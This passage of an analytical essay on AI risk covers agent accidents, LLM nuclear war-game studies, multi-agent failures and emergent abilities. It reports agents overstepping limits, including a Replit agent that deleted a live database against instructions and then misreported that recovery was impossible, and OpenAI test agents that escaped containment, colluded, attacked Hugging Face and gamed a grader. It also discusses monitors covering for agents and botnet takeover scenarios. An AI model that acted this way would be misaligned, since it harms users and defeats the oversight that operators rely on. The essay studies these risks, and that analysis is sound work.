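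Nagaraj and Lee's argument depends largely on the assumption that review can't intercept an irreversible action. That is true of some actions, but finance has many ways of making actions reversible for a while. A bank can hold a large payment for an hour, and an exchange can cancel trades, as several did in 2010. The important question is what share of agents' actions is truly irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee can't answer it because their numbers are illustrative, and they call fitting the theory to real data the central open problem.

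In 2012 a botched software update cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A language model agent with similar permissions could presumably do the same, and a fault shared by several large firms could cost billions. A large accident is therefore plausible, but a global catastrophe would require the losses to spread into employment, food supplies and government. The 2008 crisis showed that a financial collapse can do widespread and lasting damage, but it grew out of years of bad lending and heavy debt. A trading fault might set off a crisis in a system that was already that fragile, though there is little reason to think it could make a sound system that fragile within hours.

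### Software

AI has gone further in programming than in finance. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for software as a whole, partly because some companies count every line that a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool, while others count only what an agent wrote on its own.

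The best-documented accidents are small. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin tried and succeeded. In response, Replit separated the databases its agents use for development from those customers depend on, which is a classic way to loosen coupling.

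The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted part of a system in the company's cloud business to recreate it, causing a 13-hour interruption to a tool customers use to track their costs. Amazon called this user error, because an engineer had given the agent broader permissions than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool.

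Amazon may well be right about the permissions, but Perrow distrusted explanations like "user error". Investigators who look no further than the last person to touch the controls tend to leave the system unchanged. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues that companies often confuse making an AI system safe with making it work better, and that they leave responsibility for safety to front-line developers or customers. Improving an agent's accuracy would make it delete the wrong thing less often, but withholding permission to delete a live system would prevent it from doing so at all.

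Nobody keeps a full count of outages that agents have caused, and companies have good reasons not to publicise them. Google's 2024 DORA survey of software teams offers some indirect evidence, as a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in the stability of software releases. This is a correlation, and the tools of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Noah Smith describes how an AI could shut down food production. Nearly all farm and food-processing machinery in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write almost all of that software soon. An AI could then disable the machines with a malicious update, by hacking them or by wiping their programs. Smith thinks people would begin to starve within weeks, and that ten years from now there may be too few human programmers to repair the damage.

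The timetable seems too fast, because the world usually has several months' supply of grain in storage and farmers need combine harvesters for only part of the year. Failures at mills and food factories would hurt sooner. Hundreds of millions of people also live on small farms that use little or no software, and the machines in rich countries were built by different manufacturers in different decades. A simultaneous failure at harvest time in several major exporting countries could still cause a severe shortage, especially in poor countries that import their food.

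Smith doesn't rank this scenario first because he expects AI to remain fragmented. If the AI running the tractors goes wrong, people can ask a rival company's AI to fix it. He thinks this could fail if all the AIs colluded or if the rogue AI locked people out of the machines. Collusion seems far-fetched for models without independent goals. Lockout is much more plausible, and it doesn't require a rogue AI. CrowdStrike's engineers understood their mistake within hours, but the broken computers couldn't receive the correction. A rival AI might write new tractor software in minutes, but someone would still have to drive to each farm and install it.

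Faulty software can cause a large accident, as CrowdStrike's update did without any AI. AI agents have so far caused much smaller accidents. The starvation scenario would be a global catastrophe, but it requires a failure far worse than any on record, one that affects many manufacturers at a bad time of year and lasts for months despite enormous efforts to repair it.

### War games with language models

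*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which made targeting much faster. The Pentagon also plans to use AI to combine satellite, radar and other data on missile threats. These uses put models close to decisions about force, though they don't give a model control of a weapon. Researchers have therefore tested what LLMs do when they make such decisions in simulations.

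The early evidence came from Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one LLM played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could send messages and choose about three other actions from a list that ran from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. The players' instructions presented these as real and did not mention a simulation. Rivera and colleagues ran ten games per model from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

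| Model | Nuclear attacks as a share of all actions | Average number per game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13% to 0.21% | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.14% to 0.20% | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 6.7% to 7.1% | 19 to 20 |

The ranges cover the three starting points. GPT-3.5 averaged more than one nuclear attack every two weeks in the calm world, even though such attacks were a tiny share of its actions, because its countries took several hundred actions per game. GPT-4-Base, which had no training in following instructions or avoiding harm, once explained an attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it." No company would sell that model as an adviser, and all five models are now obsolete. Even the two safest models steadily built up arms, as the others did, including in games that began without any conflict.

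*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a much more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both moves took effect at the same time. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended.

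Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents pushed its already extreme moves to the top of the escalation ladder. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

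The 95% figure may overstate how often a model fired a weapon. Payne counts a model as having crossed the tactical threshold if it reached that rung or any higher one, but one of the higher rungs is a threat of strategic attack. A model that went straight to that threat would seem to count as having used tactical weapons.

The rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but deaths were not part of the conditions for winning. A player who refused to make concessions may therefore just have been playing well. Some scenarios also had a deadline, after which the side that was behind lost. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so testing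 it only without a deadline would have made it seem far less willing to escalate.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got very different results by asking single questions. They gave eight models 76 written crisis scenarios and asked what a particular country should do, with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. They varied the country and the wording, and put each version to every model five times. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

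GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models. Part of it comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had a 1.9% chance of leading to nuclear use, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found, the chance of at least one nuclear use in a game would be about 45%. The rules of Payne's game and his way of counting may account for much of the rest.

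Jensen and colleagues also found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once couldn't tell that the advice depended heavily on chance, though asking several times would at least reveal the problem.

None of these studies shows what would happen in a real crisis. Payne's study and the one by Rivera and colleagues let models decide alone, whereas a real leader would have human advisers, allies to consult and a reason to be afraid. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether a threat rate of 20% is unusually high. A government could also give its model instructions that make it more or less cautious. The studies do show that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence that it will show restraint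 in another.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that a person will make the final decision, according to Jensen and colleagues. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

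Nuclear-armed states have been reluctant to accept outside rules. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Every other nuclear-armed state abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments find it relatively easy to disavow machines that could launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have made no formal commitment to renounce them.

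A promise about the final decision also doesn't cover everything before it. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning has to rely on what the warning system reports. Agahi thinks AI could improve those reports by recognising faulty sensors and ruling out false alarms, which have caused several nuclear scares. But judging whether a launch is really an attack is harder than detecting it, because the judgment requires political and military context that a model may lack.

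A calculation with invented numbers shows why that judgement matters. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on a given day, and the system raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days. An alarm then has about a 1% chance of being real. Even if new software removed 90% of the false alarms, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. Officers who had seen the new system perform well for years might find that hard to believe. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more, and partly because the system was new and he didn't fully trust it.

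A large accident is clearly possible in conventional war, because one strike on the wrong building can kill more than fifty people and AI helps forces choose targets faster than before. A nuclear war would be at least a global catastrophe, so this domain has the worst credible outcome of the three, but it also has the weakest evidence about how likely that outcome is. There is no public evidence that any state has connected an LLM to a nuclear launch system, and no study has measured how much a model's advice would change the decision of a frightened leader who has ten minutes to make it.

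## How connected agents can do what no single model does

Developers mostly test one model at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in groups, where one agent's output becomes another's input. Even if ten agents have identical weights, the group can do things that one agent can't. The agents can divide a project, with one writing code while another looks for bugs. They can keep a shared log that outlasts any agent's session, which partly makes up for each model's lack of long-term memory. When one agent finds a method that works, the others can copy it within minutes.

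Connected agents can also copy mistakes quickly. If 100 agents work in a chain, each does its own step correctly 99% of the time, and nobody checks the work, the final result is right only about 37% of the time. If each agent also caught and fixed 80% of the errors from the step before, the result would be right about 82% of the time. The higher figure assumes that the agents have different blind spots, but agents built on the same model probably don't.

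### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. The researchers showed this by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, where drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, where they pull over to the left. Two copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. The two specialised copies failed in 31 of 40, though each was following the rules it was trained on.

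Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. Overfishing and war are examples. Conflict can occur even if every agent faithfully serves its own user, because the users may disagree. In the war games, each model acted for its own country, which contributed to the conflict.

Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. For example, rival shops' pricing programs might learn to keep prices high, or an agent that is supposed to monitor another might cover for it.

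Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing selfish aims or hiding agreements.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks by group size instead. Some can appear among two to five agents, others among dozens or hundreds, and the rest across whole networks. One small-group risk is "prompt infection", in which an agent treats text from another agent as an instruction and passes it on. Another is a gradual change in what a word means as agents paraphrase one another. The paper suggests measurements, such as how long an error takes to reach half the agents, but it reports no experiments and describes the taxonomy as "conceptual and preliminary". Its definition covers only risks that tests of single models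 can't reveal, and the taxonomy doesn't quite fit it. Sycophancy is on the list, for example, even though ChatGPT flattered millions of people without a second model being involved.

### General ability from specialised parts

A group of agents might also be more general than any of its members. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents. In their example of producing a financial report, one agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. The group can produce the report even if none of the four could do it alone.

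Tomašev and colleagues expect general ability to emerge in future networks of agents, not today's, mostly for economic reasons. The best models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialized agents, and common communication standards let those agents find and hire one another. General ability might then build up slowly, or arrive suddenly when someone releases a better program for assigning tasks. People might not notice, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a wide range of mental abilities.

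If they are right, every model in a network could lack general intelligence while the network as a whole had it. Evidence that individual models are weak would then be much less reassuring. Carlsmith's three dangerous properties (a powerful skill, planning and strategic awareness) could belong to three different agents. In the earlier scenario, a person provided the planning that the model lacked, but another agent might provide it instead. California's rules for frontier models also wouldn't apply to such a network if every model in it was below the computing threshold.

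Counting networks that include people risks making the claim true by definition, because a company whose staff use chatbots can already do nearly anything people can do. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem, and would count such a network, in a weaker sense, only if the agents set the objectives and the people do narrow jobs for them.

A patchwork also needs parts with different gaps. A system that gave each task to the better of GPT-4 and GPT-5 would score 57% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, the same as GPT-5 alone, because GPT-4 isn't ahead on any of the ten abilities. Both models score zero for storing long-term memories, so adding more copies of either wouldn't help, but giving them a shared log might. The most useful parts of a patchwork may therefore be the records and tools around the models rather than additional models.

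### How much teams gain

A team should at least do better than its best member to support the patchwork claim. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) distinguishes weak synergy, in which a team beats its members' average, from strong synergy, in which it matches or beats its best member. Human teams usually achieve strong synergy only when they know who the expert is and can check whether an answer is right.

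*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, with the same computing budget for each. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. Errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked the results, but about 4-fold when a coordinator checked them.

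Connecting agents brings small gains on ordinary exam questions. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared methods on a broad multiple-choice test, giving each a similar amount of computation. Choosing one model's most common answer scored 68.7%, a debate between agents scored 70.0%, and combining several models' answers scored 71.4%.

Much larger gains appear on long tasks with clear feedback. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and shared their discoveries in a common folder. Teams of five solved 8.0% of games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Matching the team took 33 separate agents. A single agent failed one game in all 64 attempts, but teams of five solved it 65% of the time.

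Luck can't easily explain that last result. No successes in 64 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%. Even at that rate, at least one of five separate agents would succeed only about 21% of the time.

Still, the teams solved only 4 of the 25 games, and Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on this test. So a team of weaker agents gained an ability before a single agent did, as the patchwork idea predicts, but single agents caught up within months. On programming tasks where agents couldn't reliably tell which partial solution was better, two agents that communicated did no better than two that worked separately.

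Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, asked what to do with a budget of 100 agents. They could work alone, form one big team, or form ten teams of ten, and in every case an automatic scorer picked the best solution. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of $N$ independent attempts is

$$\mu+\sigma a_N$$

where $\mu$ is the average score of one attempt, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. For ten attempts $a_N$ is about 1.5, and for 100 it is about 2.5.

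On one machine-learning task, a lone agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts a best score of about 82 from 100 lone agents and about 92 from ten teams of ten. The ten teams make only ten attempts, but cooperation raises their average enough to more than make up for this. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it can't discard a bad one.

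In the experiments, ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks. On the hardest mathematical task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, against 19.0 for the best lone agent. Ten teams of ten also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested a team that large. On those tasks, single teams did worse with 100 members than with 64. In most cases there were only a few runs at each size, so this is weak evidence of a limit on group size.

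Teams did worse with a manager on the tasks Wang and colleagues reported. This seems to contradict the advantage of coordinators in finance, but it is probably because the automatic scorer already caught mistakes, so the manager mostly caused delays.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, offer a more general explanation for why studies disagree. A model makes more mistakes as its input grows longer. Replacing it with a fresh agent avoids this, but some information gets lost in the handover. Suppose the chance of an error is $\varepsilon(c)$ when the input contains $c$ tokens, the instructions take up $c_0$ tokens, and each step adds $k$ more. One agent then completes $L$ steps with probability

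$$\prod_{t=1}^{L}\bigl(1-\varepsilon(c_0+kt)\bigr)$$

In a relay, $c$ falls back to a low value whenever a new agent takes over, but each handover slightly reduces the chance of success. In the paper's illustrative example of checking a ledger, an agent's chance of error rises from about 1% on its first entry to 19% on its hundredth, and each handover multiplies the chance of success by about 0.98. One agent would check 20 entries without an error 57% of the time, compared with 71% for a relay of agents that each check five. For 100 entries, the chances are about 1 in 50,000 for one agent and 16% for the relay.

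The two researchers then measured both drawbacks for one model on a real version of the task. They correctly predicted that the relay would do better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the forecast each time. If a model never lost accuracy on long inputs, the relay would have no advantage.

Having many agents achieves very little by itself. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted problems on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. Over 98% of their 2,158 difficult exam questions got no reply. Discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of the questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered 15.7% correctly. They also posted 50 threads that only asked agents to continue a count, and 35 got no reply. The test is partly unfair to the agents, since nobody had told them to solve problems for strangers.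 When agents did attempt easy arithmetic problems whose facts were spread over several comments, they got 11 out of 12 right.

These results show teams becoming much better at particular tasks, especially when it is easy to see what worked, but they don't show a network becoming generally intelligent. Success at hacking is often easy to see, because an attacker either gets in or doesn't. One of the 12 tasks was a browser-security test scored from 0 to 16, on which a lone agent averaged 3.75 and a team of ten averaged 5.40. Wang and colleagues point out that a safety test of single agents may therefore underestimate what a group can do.

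### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, got out of the test environment and attacked systems they hadn't been asked to attack. Early reports described a single agent. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR later found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

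OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that sharing work took the agents "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". They divided up the work and offered one another help, but they also got in one another's way, and some refused to take part. One agent recognised that a step was probably unauthorised and paused, then carried on when another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, told it to go ahead. This is close to what Bisconti and colleagues call prompt infection, and it is better evidence for that part of their taxonomy than anything in their paper.

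The damage was small, far below the level of a large accident. According to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had cheated to complete its task, not gone rogue. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own.

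Woodward was speaking in July, before the full investigation. The findings support him on the motive, since the agents were looking for answers to the test, but this narrow aim did not keep their behaviour within limits. Most of the agents already had the right answer, according to OpenAI, and many continued for days because they wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access that the group might use.

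OpenAI also found that its normal product set-up made models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this kind of test. It believes its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made both assessments in hindsight, knowing what to look for, but they still suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal.

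### Amodei's botnet forecast

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, about as misaligned as this one, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that follow an attacker's commands. Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that experts doubted such a takeover was feasible.

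Botnets are old and don't require much intelligence. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese column about the forecast, recalls that Mirai, a botnet from a decade ago, spread by trying common factory passwords. It also describes four botnets that the US Justice Department acted against in March 2026. Together they had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers, or about one in 7,000 of the world's roughly 20 billion connected devices. Taking over even 1% of the world's devices would require a botnet more than 60 times as large as those four combined.

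The forecast depends on three things. Models have to keep getting better at hacking, which seems likely given their recent progress. Their alignment has to stay about as bad, even though OpenAI delayed training runs to work on it and now trains its models to stop when a task is impossible. And some company has to let a group of agents escape again, which is plausible because Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

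The agents must also cooperate on a huge scale. The teams of 100 in the experiments did worse than smaller ones, but that may not matter much here, because hijacking millions of devices consists mostly of separate jobs. Even a very inefficient group could do many of them.

Persistence looks like the weakest part of the forecast. A hijacked camera can't run a large language model. The July agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and the company could stop them once it understood what was happening. To survive a shutdown like that, a group of agents would have to copy its model's weights to other powerful computers and stay unnoticed, or leave behind ordinary malicious software that spreads on its own. METR judged in early 2026 that agents couldn't yet make a rogue deployment very robust. "The entire internet" is also a very strong claim, because its devices run different software from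 thousands of manufacturers, and defenders would have capable models too.

The $300 billion loss in the forecast would be about 55 times the estimated cost of the CrowdStrike outage to large American companies. The world economy produces roughly that much every day, so the figure fits a severe disruption that lasts for days, or a milder one that nobody can get rid of, better than a complete loss of the internet for months. A botnet that caused $1 billion of damage a day would cost $21 billion if it were cleared in three weeks, but $365 billion if that took a year.

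Amodei adds that the possible damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful, but gives no figure. To become a global catastrophe, an attack would have to shut down hospitals, water systems and food deliveries in many countries for long enough to kill vast numbers of people. A takeover of the internet wouldn't automatically do this, because attackers usually leave hijacked devices running so they can use them.

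## Why new abilities can arrive earlier than expected

Amodei's botnet forecast assumes that models will keep getting better at hacking, and quickly. This assumption is hard to check, partly because researchers have argued since 2022 about whether LLMs gain abilities gradually or in jumps, and they use "jump" to mean at least three things. A test score may rise sharply from one model to the next, the network may change abruptly inside so that it can process a task in a new way, or an ability may appear sooner than forecasters expected. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a score can rise sharply while the network changes gradually, and steady progress will surprise people who underestimated its speed. Surprise matters most for safety, because companies and governments prepare for a danger according to when they expect it.

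### The dispute over emergent abilities

An LLM's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation, but the curve doesn't show when a model will learn to add.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) repeats well-known figures from an arithmetic test in which a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

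Predictions that scale will not be enough to produce an ability can also be wrong. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google later trained a model with the same basic design, using about eight times as much computation, and it did better than guessing.

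A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has $L$ steps, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting the whole task right is

$$p^L$$

As models grow, $p$ may rise smoothly, but $p^L$ stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. For a task with 20 steps:

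| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

A small test makes it even harder to see an ability developing. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time and tries 50 tasks, each of which requires 20 correct steps. It would more likely than not fail them all, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability entirely.

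Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but wrote many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. In an article, Stanford HAI, the AI institute at their university, suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

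The scoring method may not fully explain sudden gains. Wei and colleagues noted that loss can improve while a score stays flat, but they pointed out that sudden gains also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gave models partial credit on exam questions, based on the probability they assigned to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training. In October 2026 the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergence as contested.

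### When only complete success does harm

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about how predictable abilities are. Even if they are right about every case they examined, a predictable ability can still be dangerous. Many harmful tasks succeed only if every step does. An attack program that gets 19 of its 20 steps right usually doesn't get into the computer. For such tasks, the all-or-nothing score corresponds to the harm, so a steep rise in that score is a steep rise in the ability to do harm. The smoother curve of per-step accuracy helps predict this rise only if someone measures it and knows roughly how many steps the task has.

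An attacker who can retry may succeed even when any single attempt would probably fail. At a per-step accuracy of 0.80, 100 independent attempts give about a 69% chance of at least one success. At 0.95, five attempts give about an 89% chance. So if attempts take little effort and failures go unnoticed, the model becomes dangerous well before its benchmark score starts to rise. If a failed attempt alerts the defender or wastes scarce materials, the single-attempt score is a better guide to the danger.

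The steps in a real task aren't independent or equally hard. An agent may notice and correct a mistake, which raises its chance of success above $p^L$. Or one step may be completely beyond the model, so it fails no matter how many times it tries. Learning that step could then raise the success rate from zero to something substantial, with no gradual increase to measure.

### Skills that some training runs never learn

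Most studies of scale train one model of each size, because training is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models. Models of the same size shared data and settings and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The split remained when the researchers replaced strict marking with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule can't fully explain the split.

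Random variation between training runs could make a skill seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose that 30% of training runs produce a model with the skill at one size, and 70% do at the next size up. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The researcher would probably conclude that the skill appears between the two sizes, even though the smaller model had a 30% chance of learning it.

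The evidence from real language models is more limited. Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, randomised its last layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near zero while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times the size scored roughly 25% or better every time. But much of the skill was just answering in multiple-choice format, which is very different from designing an attack.

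Their grammar experiment is more worrying. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a cruder one based on word order. Most of the six-layer models applied the correct rule perfectly to new sentences, but some applied the wrong rule every time. If dangerous behaviour works like this, safety tests on one training run may be a poor guide to a second run with the same recipe.

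Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a network when a skill appears. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with many saved versions from each training run, using ten random seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared earlier in the text. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned it, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply within a short stretch of training.

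The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a network draws on. To test whether this change was the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took a version of the model from just before the jump and gave it the attention patterns of the version just after. Replacing the patterns in only 16 of the small units that compute attention produced most of the ability. The earlier version evidently already had most of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns.

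This is good evidence that abrupt internal changes happen, and it is compatible with a smooth loss curve because the average of thousands of small jumps at different times looks smooth. But Baherwani and colleagues studied elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they leave open whether the same happens with sophisticated skills in large models.

### Attempts at forecasting

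If skills appear at random moments, developers would want advance warning. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) obtained such warning in very small models for one skill, induction, which is the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Part of a network usually learns to attend to the previous token before the network can do induction. Howe trained 30 networks that differed only in their random seed and watched for this precursor.

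The precursor appeared a median of 975 training steps before induction, or about 15% of the training run. The networks developed the precursor in almost exactly the same order as they learned induction. A warning based on loss predicted this order equally well but gave only about 50 steps' notice. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on 20 new networks with different settings. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them.

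Howe also tried to make the rule fail, by designing an artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons. In that language, the precursor gave a false alarm in all ten networks that were unable to learn induction. Combining it with an early sign of induction itself removed the false alarms, but that fix required knowing how induction works inside a network. Like forecasts of rare failures, this method requires knowing what to look for, and nobody knows the corresponding precursor for designing a pathogen or running a cyberattack.

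Other forecasters try to predict test scores without looking for a mechanism. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's worked solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model may recognise the right next step before it can find the whole solution by itself, so this can reveal progress while the ordinary score is still zero. A combination of such measures ranked 18 reasoning models with a correlation of 0.81 to their actual performance on difficult tests, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. When the researchers extrapolated to 18 times as much computation, their error was about half that of other methods. They also cite earlier work which found that only a minority of attempts to predict test scores from scale extrapolate reliably.

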